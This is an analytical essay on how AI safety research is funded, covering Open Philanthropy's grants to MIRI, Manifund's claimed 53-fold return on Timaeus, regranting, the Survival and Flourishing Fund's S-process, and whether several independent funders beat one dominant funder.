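| Year | General support grant | Period | Main influence on the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | The funder's own long review |
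| 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | A very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | A committee |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Two years | The same committee |

The 2017 increase was largely due to one outstanding machine learning researcher who admired MIRI's work on "logical induction", its answer to the problem of unproved statements. Of the five results, this was the only one the academics hadn't reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that its advisers' opinions on balance still left the funder sceptical, but that it now had a more robust case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. This is a reasonable way for a hits-based funder to respond to disagreement, though a single reviewer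 is a weak basis for a sevenfold increase.

The committee that investigated the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* also set the size of the 2020 grant by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy said in 2020 that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) much as before. Its four grants to MIRI came to about $14.6 million. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021.

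By then MIRI was mostly working on a newer, more engineering-heavy set of projects that it had begun in 2017. In some of them, it was looking for ways to build AI that didn't rely on today's machine learning. It had also adopted a policy of not disclosing this research by default (MIRI, 2018). So the funder had studied one agenda at length, and its general support then helped pay for another that outsiders couldn't read about.

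In December 2020, eight months after announcing its largest grant, MIRI dropped its new research push as its main focus because its executive director, Nate Soares, and co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". A year earlier, MIRI had described steady progress but disappointing results. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, so research that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if the underlying theory might be right.

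MIRI publicly admitted that its project had failed, though a single-agenda organization has strong reasons to avoid such an admission. Its leaders' fear of running out of time probably made this easier, as did having most of the next year's budget covered, so they could admit failure without closing the organization. MIRI had also kept several smaller research programmes going, so it was never purely a single-bet grantee.

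MIRI considered hosting a more diverse portfolio of research but didn't. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and scaled its research back. Malo Bourgon (2024) explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI turned towards policy and public communication in 2023 because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. The update includes a dissent from a colleague who thought research was still what MIRI did best.

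The change saved the organization, but some of its staff lost their jobs. MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June to continue independently. In August, team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had no funding yet, and that the decision process, grant applications and job hunting had used up much of his research time that year. He was still seeking funding for his research in July 2026.

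MIRI couldn't assume its donors would fund its new plan. It had $16 million in reserve but didn't know how many supporters of its old research would pay for campaigning (MIRI, 2024). It lived on those reserves for another year, then held its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025), which raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Few organizations could wait that long for donors to judge a new direction.

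The failure alone doesn't show that the $14.6 million was a mistake, because a funder that backs projects with a 10% chance of success should expect nine in ten to fail. The better criticism is that Open Philanthropy stated its conditions in 2016 and then let them lapse. MIRI did produce one impressive result, but once it stopped publishing most of its main research, nobody outside could check whether the case for MIRI was getting stronger. A funder that supports secret research needs at least one trusted person who can read it.

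### Did Timaeus return 53 times the money?

Timaeus began as a six-month project on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training. It received its first funding in August 2023, $143,000 from people Manifund had given budgets to regrant. One of them, Evan Hubinger, was a researcher at MIRI in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving granted $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution.

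Manifund (2026) asked what the first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund's regrantors had given away in total.

The figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Manifund called the 20% conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but nothing in the grant determines the right share. Manifund also assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself each year. The calculation leaves out dilution, which reduces startup investors' share after each later round.

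| Assumption | Return on the 2023 donations |
|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 times |
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit | 133 times |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 times |
| Only the unconditional $108 million counts | 36 times |
| Three later rounds each sell 20% of the organization | 27 times |

If the early donors' share shrank as in the last row, the $143,000 would be worth about $3.9 million, no longer enough to pay back all the regranting.

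A more basic problem is that money raised from a later funder measures that funder's opinion. Investors value a startup by estimating the profits it will eventually pay its owners, but Coefficient Giving's grant is a cost that it hopes will lead to something useful. The 53-fold return will stay the same even if all of Resolution's research fails.

The grant is still evidence that the agenda is sound, and Bayes' rule gives a better idea of how strong that evidence is. If a large funder eventually backs 60% of sound agendas and 20% of doomed ones, its backing raises an agenda's chance of being sound from 10% to 25%. That is a substantial increase, but an agenda that started at 10% can't become 53 times as likely to work, because its chance would exceed 100%.

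Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, says the early money let the group start months sooner. That head start is probably the best measure of what the regrantors added, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave three times as much later that year. If the group would have started anyway, the regrantors deserve credit for the earlier start but not for all of the group's later work.

Manifund later listed the Timaeus grant first among its best early grants, which it picked with help from an AI system that ranked them in hindsight. It has published all its regrants, so anyone can count the failures too. A fair test would be to choose a date, take every grant made before it and ask independent researchers which ones had mattered.

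The blog Astral Codex Ten, which has given away about $3 million in small grants, tried a similar startup comparison more cautiously. Its *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* estimates the value of the companies that the grants helped start, but treats the result only as a sanity check. The blogger was most ambivalent about his science grants. Many had led to published papers, but he couldn't tell whether anything useful had changed as a result.

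### Thirty to sixty people

Careful evaluation takes time from people who are in short supply. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made the estimate in 20 minutes and had little confidence in it. If it is roughly right and the field gives away $1 billion a year, each full-time equivalent is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million a year.

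Funders would struggle to spend 100 hours on every organization, as Dewey did on MIRI. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2025, so spending 100 hours on each would take more than 20,000 hours. The former grantmaker guessed that he had spent a third of his time on things other than grants, such as advising grantees. If a typical grantmaker has 1,200 hours a year for investigations, 20,000 hours is a year's work for about 17 people, or more than a quarter of the profession even by the higher estimate of its size.

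He also regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. Reviewing existing grantees leaves less time for new ones, so funders should save long reviews for organizations that are expensive, hard to understand and close to a large renewal. For a one-year grant of $100,000, making the grant and seeing what happens often costs less than a long review.

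AI forecasters might take over some of the work. In 2026 FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, tried it on 18 AI safety proposals that were open at the end of July. For each one, the tool estimated the chance that some outside body would make serious use of the work by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the request or all of it. The difference between the forecasts is meant to show the donation's effect, which Open Philanthropy never tried to measure with its forecasts.

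Full funding raised the estimated chance by 31 percentage points for ControlAI, which wanted members of parliament to sign its campaign statements, and by 11 points for Demski's research. It raised the chance for Timaeus by only 3 points, from 46% to 49%, which seems sensible because Timaeus had just announced that it was joining an organization with $160 million.

Nobody will know how accurate these forecasts are until 2029. They also reward quick adoption by people who are already influential. An agenda that might transform the field in eight years but interests nobody in the first two would score badly. The system searched the web but didn't speak to the applicants. It could help a grantmaker decide whom to call first, but it would miss most of what Dewey learned in his conversations at MIRI.

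### A new agenda or a closed organization?

When an agenda fails, the funder can stop paying or let the team try something else. The right decision depends on the cause of the failure. Soares didn't know whether MIRI's project had failed because of his team's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the theory. If a capable team has tested a theory well and found it wrong, the funder should want to keep the team. If the team worked badly, the agenda may be worth trying again with different people, and giving the same team a new agenda would probably waste more money. If the problem is too hard for anyone now, the team may still do well on an easier one.

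An existing team has an advantage because it has already hired people and learned to work together. Suppose a new organization would have a 10% chance of success if it got properly started, but a 30% risk of never doing so. Its overall chance is 7%. An experienced team that switches to an agenda slightly outside its expertise might have an 8% chance, so it would be the better choice. If the team has to replace half its staff to make the switch, it loses most of that advantage.

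The funder should treat the new agenda as a new application and compare it with the best proposals from elsewhere. It should also consider how the change affects the rest of its portfolio, since a team that leaves an unpopular theory for a crowded area may add little there.

Small funders already accept changes like this. One team received an Astral Codex Ten grant for software to check drug trials, then switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out. The blog's author approved, though he wondered what the original project might have achieved. Another grantee found that his neuroscience project would take more work than the grant could cover, so he turned to something else and returned the money.

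MIRI has argued for even more freedom. In a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser, it said it wanted to try various unusual things with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying each one. A funder that agrees to this is betting on the leaders' judgment rather than an agenda. That can be a good bet, but the funder should judge the leaders on how they choose and abandon projects. By that standard, MIRI's 2020 announcement counts in its favour.

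A funder also gets more honest reports if people don't automatically lose their jobs when they admit failure. It could promise an exit grant of six months' salaries, and fair consideration of the next idea, to any team that declares that its agenda has failed and publishes a clear account of why. For a team that spends $3 million a year, the grant would cost at most $1.5 million, compared with $6 million for two more years of a failed agenda.

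## Can a funder diversify its judgement as well as its grants?

A funder can make a hundred grants and be wrong about all of them for the same reason. If its grantmakers believe that mathematical theory can't keep pace with AI, they will turn down good theorists. Careful reviews of existing grantees won't expose the mistake, because the theorists never become grantees.

More reviewers don't necessarily help. Suppose a grantmaker wrongly rejects 60% of the good projects she sees, and an equally fallible colleague joins her.

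| Arrangement | Good projects the funder misses |
|---|---|
| One grantmaker | 60% |
| Two with unrelated mistakes, and both must approve | 84% |
| Two who always agree, and either can fund a project | 60% |
| Two who share half their mistakes, and either can fund a project | 43% |
| Two with unrelated mistakes, and either can fund a project | 36% |

If two grantmakers each reject 60% of good projects, and half of those mistakes come from a shared belief, both will reject the same 30%. Hiring eight more people with that belief would not lower that share. A new colleague makes the funder's errors less correlated only if she has different blind spots and can fund projects that the others have rejected, rather than just approve or block the ones they have chosen.

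### Freedom for the funder's own staff

The simplest way for a funder to diversify its judgement is to let individual staff members choose grants. Coefficient Giving doesn't require consensus for its grants. Senior leaders formally approve them but often defer to the staff who know a cause best. Experienced staff can approve some discretionary grants quickly when the potential benefit is large, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

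Requiring a leader's approval blocks far fewer good projects when the leader tends to defer to the grantmaker. If the leader approves 90% of the good projects that a grantmaker recommends, the funder misses 64% of good projects, compared with 84% if the leader judges each one from scratch. But the leader can't approve a project that the grantmaker never recommended.

Senior approval still filters out some projects. Coefficient Giving wants the worst plausible outcome of a grant to be acceptable, so a manager may stop a project that could cause a scandal or set back a policy, even if its grantmaker loves it. Staff also earn their autonomy by answering hard questions, reasoning clearly and working through disagreements with their managers. This is a sensible way to train people, but it gives the most freedom to those who have learned to argue in ways their managers find convincing. Good Ventures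 sits above the managers and can close a whole area, as it did in 2024.

Staff autonomy probably does a lot to keep the malaria team and the AI team from making the same mistakes. It does less within AI safety, where two of the technical grantmakers have backgrounds in interpretability. The funder could get more from its current staff by giving each grantmaker a small budget for projects a colleague has turned down. In the example above, two grantmakers who share half their mistakes would then miss 43% of good projects instead of 60%.

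### Regranting

A funder can also let outsiders choose some of its grants. In regranting, it gives people budgets and lets them make grants on their own judgement, usually while they hold another job. Manifund has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. In 2025, its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $150,000 each.

Manifund set out two possible sizes for its 2026 regranting program. With another $2 million, it would give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each to start, then top up the budgets of those who made exciting grants. With its target of $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 regrantors with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others. Those starting budgets come to $4 million, leaving up to $1 million for top-ups and running costs. Manifund also wanted employees of AI companies, who had been some of its best regrantors, to fund part of their own budgets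 now that they had money.

Manifund's main argument is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. Most people who know a field well have found one or two excellent opportunities that nobody else has, but few have found fifty.

One such opportunity involved Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. In October 2023, the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Long was unsure whether to ask for support. Becker gave him $7,200, which let him spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluations of leading AI models. Good Ventures withdrew from research on digital minds in 2024, so the field needed another funder to make the first decision.

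Manifund's successes also suggest that its regrantors are less independent than their number implies. Five of the six top hits it lists received money from at least one of Becker, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch. Four regrantors together backed Timaeus, which is one of the six. This doesn't look like 13 people searching separately, though Becker, Hubinger and Abramovitch may simply have better judgement than the others.

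A regrantor can spend a first budget on something Manifund's staff dislike, but the staff decide which grants are exciting enough to earn a top-up. After a few years, the regrantors with the largest budgets will tend to be those whose taste resembles the staff's. Regranting makes errors less correlated at the start, when budgets are small. To preserve this benefit, Manifund could renew a few budgets by lottery, or favour regrantors whose good grants nobody else would have made.

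### How the S-process works

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone further in building disagreement into its decisions. In its "S-process" (short for simulation process), a group of recommenders estimate the marginal value of money to each applicant, meaning how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). An algorithm then gives the recommenders turns at allocating money, which goes wherever the recommender whose turn it is thinks it would do the most good. In a 2021 round, each turn was worth $1,000.

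Suppose Ada and Ben each have $200,000 to allocate among a theory group, a control lab and a training course. They take turns, giving $100,000 at a time. Ada loves the theory group, while Ben thinks it is worthless.

| Applicant | Ada: first $100,000 | Ada: second $100,000 | Ben: first $100,000 | Ben: second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Control lab | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
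| Training course | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Ada goes first and funds the theory group, which she values most, at 10. Ben funds the control lab. On her next turn, Ada values another $100,000 for the theory group at 7 and another $100,000 for the control lab at only 6, because Ben has already given the lab its first $100,000. She chooses the theory group again. Ben then funds the training course. The theory group ends up with $200,000 and the others with $100,000 each.

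If the funder had averaged the two sets of values instead, the theory group's first $100,000 would have scored 5. The four best uses of the money would have scored 8, 6.5, 6.5 and 5.5, so the control lab and the training course would have received $200,000 each. Averaging uses both opinions, but it would have left the theory group, the project on which they differ most, with no money.

Ben can try to change Ada's mind, since recommenders discuss and revise their scores before the amounts become final. But he can't take money from the theory group by scoring it even lower. If he can't persuade her, he can only disendorse the grant publicly, which the fund marks with an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows two asterisks beside the Charter Cities Institute but still recommends $119,000 for it.

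### Whose disagreement counts?

The process also produces large differences within AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders in three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. Of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI, $1,561,000 came from the three Freedom recommenders and $46,000 from the six Main recommenders. The gap overstates the disagreement, because two of the Main recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work at MIRI, and the rules of an earlier round barred recommenders from funding organizations with which they had a conflict of interest. Still, MIRI would have received very little if the money had depended on broad agreement.

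The fund also includes a simulated recommender that averages everyone's values, which allocated about a tenth of the money in 2025. It gave MIRI nothing but supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI. A funder can therefore reserve some money for projects that many people like without requiring every project to have broad support.

Tallinn still has a great deal of influence over the result. He sets a value curve for each recommender, much as the recommenders do for applicants, and can adjust the final grants. In 2025 the fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but Freedom ended up with $14 million and Fairness with $1.8 million. In 2021, Tallinn also chose the recommenders, looking for a variety of perspectives and leaving part of the selection to chance. This works well if the donor likes to fund people he disagrees with,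 as Tallinn seems to, but another donor could use the same algorithm with twelve recommenders who all share his opinions.

Some choices happen before the recommenders see anything. The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration in its 2026 round only to applicants who first win a small "speculation grant". Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, complains in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the fund's small board has been risk averse and opinionated about which grants it allows. If he is right, the board's beliefs affect every recommender's options.

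Recommenders also have little time. In 2026, the fund asked them for 30 hours of work and gave them about 200 applications, which comes to nine minutes each. One recommender in that round thought he hadn't read a single application in full, and reported that his colleagues often relied on AI summaries (*SFF is very suboptimal*, 2026). The fund replied that it required opinions on only 50 applications, but that still leaves 36 minutes each, including meetings.

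The summaries are a problem for independence as well as for quality. If an AI system misdescribes a difficult theory, everyone who relies on its summary may reject the theory for the same wrong reason. The recommender also found that some value curves didn't match people's opinions. One colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them after the recommender objected. Another recommender, who thought he might be that colleague, said the figure made more sense in context.

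The same critic pointed out that nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. A single-agenda organization with an eight-year plan may have to explain itself to a mostly new group every time, which gives it fresh chances but makes its income hard to predict. The critic still thought the process produced over half the value a better system could get from the same budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as a recommender four times, accepted the criticisms in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) but remained positive overall.

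Researchers could test how independent the recommenders are by comparing their initial and final scores, which recommenders are allowed to share as long as they protect other people's anonymity. If the final scores are much closer together than the initial ones, discussion is making the recommenders agree. They might have corrected each other's mistakes, or the most confident person might have persuaded everyone. A later review of projects whose scores fell during the discussion would help show which happened.

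### Opening the process to more funders

*Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes a new platform for which Habryka adopted the S-process and which any number of funders can join. He expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due around 22 October 2026 and a new round every three months. Funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly. Funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would pay up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second funder covers the rest.

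No funder or evaluator can veto another's grant. Evaluators can ignore subjects they don't understand, so a specialist in learning theory doesn't need to spend hours on AI policy. These are improvements for applicants with unusual agendas, because they need to persuade only one well-informed person who can direct money.

However, Habryka personally selects every evaluator whom a funder doesn't bring in. Tallinn is one of the biggest funders, and Mowshowitz evaluates for both the platform and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Habryka names Dustin Moskovitz as the other big funder, and Moskovitz's money already supports most of the field through Coefficient Giving. His participation could add independence if he follows evaluators who disagree with Coefficient Giving's staff, but evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which gives them a reason to appeal to the largest donors.

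Mowshowitz worries that new donors will otherwise fund cautious, bureaucratic organizations that "make correlated mistakes". Lightcone Commons should reduce that risk if new donors bring evaluators from outside the existing circle. If the donors all follow the same four or five well-known people, the platform will mostly make it easier to pay for those people's opinions.

### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

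All of these mechanisms leave one organization or donor with the final say over most of the field's money. In July 2026, an adviser to major donors argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He told readers to discount his argument because he had a conflict of interest.

His argument concerns judgement as well as the dangers of depending on one funder. He thinks smart people hedge against each other's mistakes better in separate organizations than in the same office. When a decision is close, say 60 to 40, one funder will usually choose the favoured option, while a second might choose the other. A dominant funder also influences which ideas anyone evaluates, because smaller funders tend to follow its lead.

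A single funder with twice the money can fund projects further down its own list. Suppose this reduces the share of good projects it misses from 60% to 50%. Two funders that share half their mistakes would do better, missing 43%. But if they shared four fifths of their mistakes, they would miss 51%, slightly more than the single large funder. The case for a second funder therefore depends on how much its judgement would differ from the first's.

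That makes the shared hiring pool a serious objection. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a new funder might hire them away from Coefficient Giving, and they would bring the same training and friends. The adviser replies that many capable people work elsewhere or are available, including some of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. Those aid professionals could be excellent at choosing health programmes, but few could judge a theorem about neural networks. A new AI safety funder would do better to recruit mathematicians, computer scientists and managers of risky government research, then give them time to learn the field.

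A new funder would also make worse decisions at first. If it missed 75% of good projects, and 30% of good projects fell into a blind spot it shared with the older funder, the two together would miss 49%. That is hardly better than one funder of twice the size, at least until the new staff improve. The adviser suggests that donors expand existing mid-sized funders instead of starting new ones. This avoids some early mistakes, though an established funder may already share more of the field's assumptions.

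Two funders would duplicate some work, and might both make large grants to the same organization without realizing it. They can avoid this by sharing their grant amounts but not their opinions of the applicants. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants ran rounds at the same time, with different recommenders and similar applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. Lightspeed fixed its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders took them into account. Lightspeed recommended $29,400 for Timaeus, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $426,000. Lightspeed's recommenders may have expected the other group to provide most of the money, so the gap doesn't reliably show how much the two groups disagreed. But having a second group of recommenders made a large difference to Timaeus, even though both programmes had the same main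 donor.

Duplicated reviews can be worth paying for. A second funder that accepts the first one's review to save time also accepts any mistakes in it. It could save time more safely by sharing checks on an applicant's legal status and accounts while doing its own review of the research.

### When one enthusiastic funder is too many

The most troubling objection is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs only the most optimistic of them to say yes. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly supporting a harmful project. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n funders supports it is

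1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 10% for two funders and 23% for five. The adviser finds it reassuring that there would probably be fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size. Yet with fifteen the chance would be 54%, so the limit is less reassuring than it sounds. Independence rescues good projects that others have misjudged, and it rescues bad ones in exactly the same way.

A single dominant funder can also make a harmful grant, and it has no peer to dissuade it. The adviser expects a few funders who share their assessments to avoid most of the danger. They would probably avoid some of it, but if they always deferred to the group's opinion, they would lose the independence that justified having several funders.

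Requiring a second approval for dangerous projects is a better compromise. The table assumes five funders who judge independently, each with a 40% chance of supporting a good project and a 5% chance of supporting a harmful one.

| Rule | A good project gets funded | A harmful project gets funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides alone | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of five can fund it | 92% | 23% |
| Any two of five must approve | 66% | 2% |
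| All five must approve | 1% | Almost never |

When funders judge independently, the two-approval rule beats a lone funder on both counts. It still rejects about a quarter of the good projects that would be funded if one approval were enough, so funders shouldn't apply it to everything. Any one funder should be free to pay for an attempt to prove a theorem about debate, because failure would waste only some money and a few years of work. A project that might publish a way around the safeguards on dangerous AI models is different, because nobody can take the information back.

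Funders would need to agree in advance on which kinds of project need a second approval, and each would have to investigate before reading the other's verdict. If the second funder approves a project mainly because the first was enthusiastic, the second approval adds little independent judgement.
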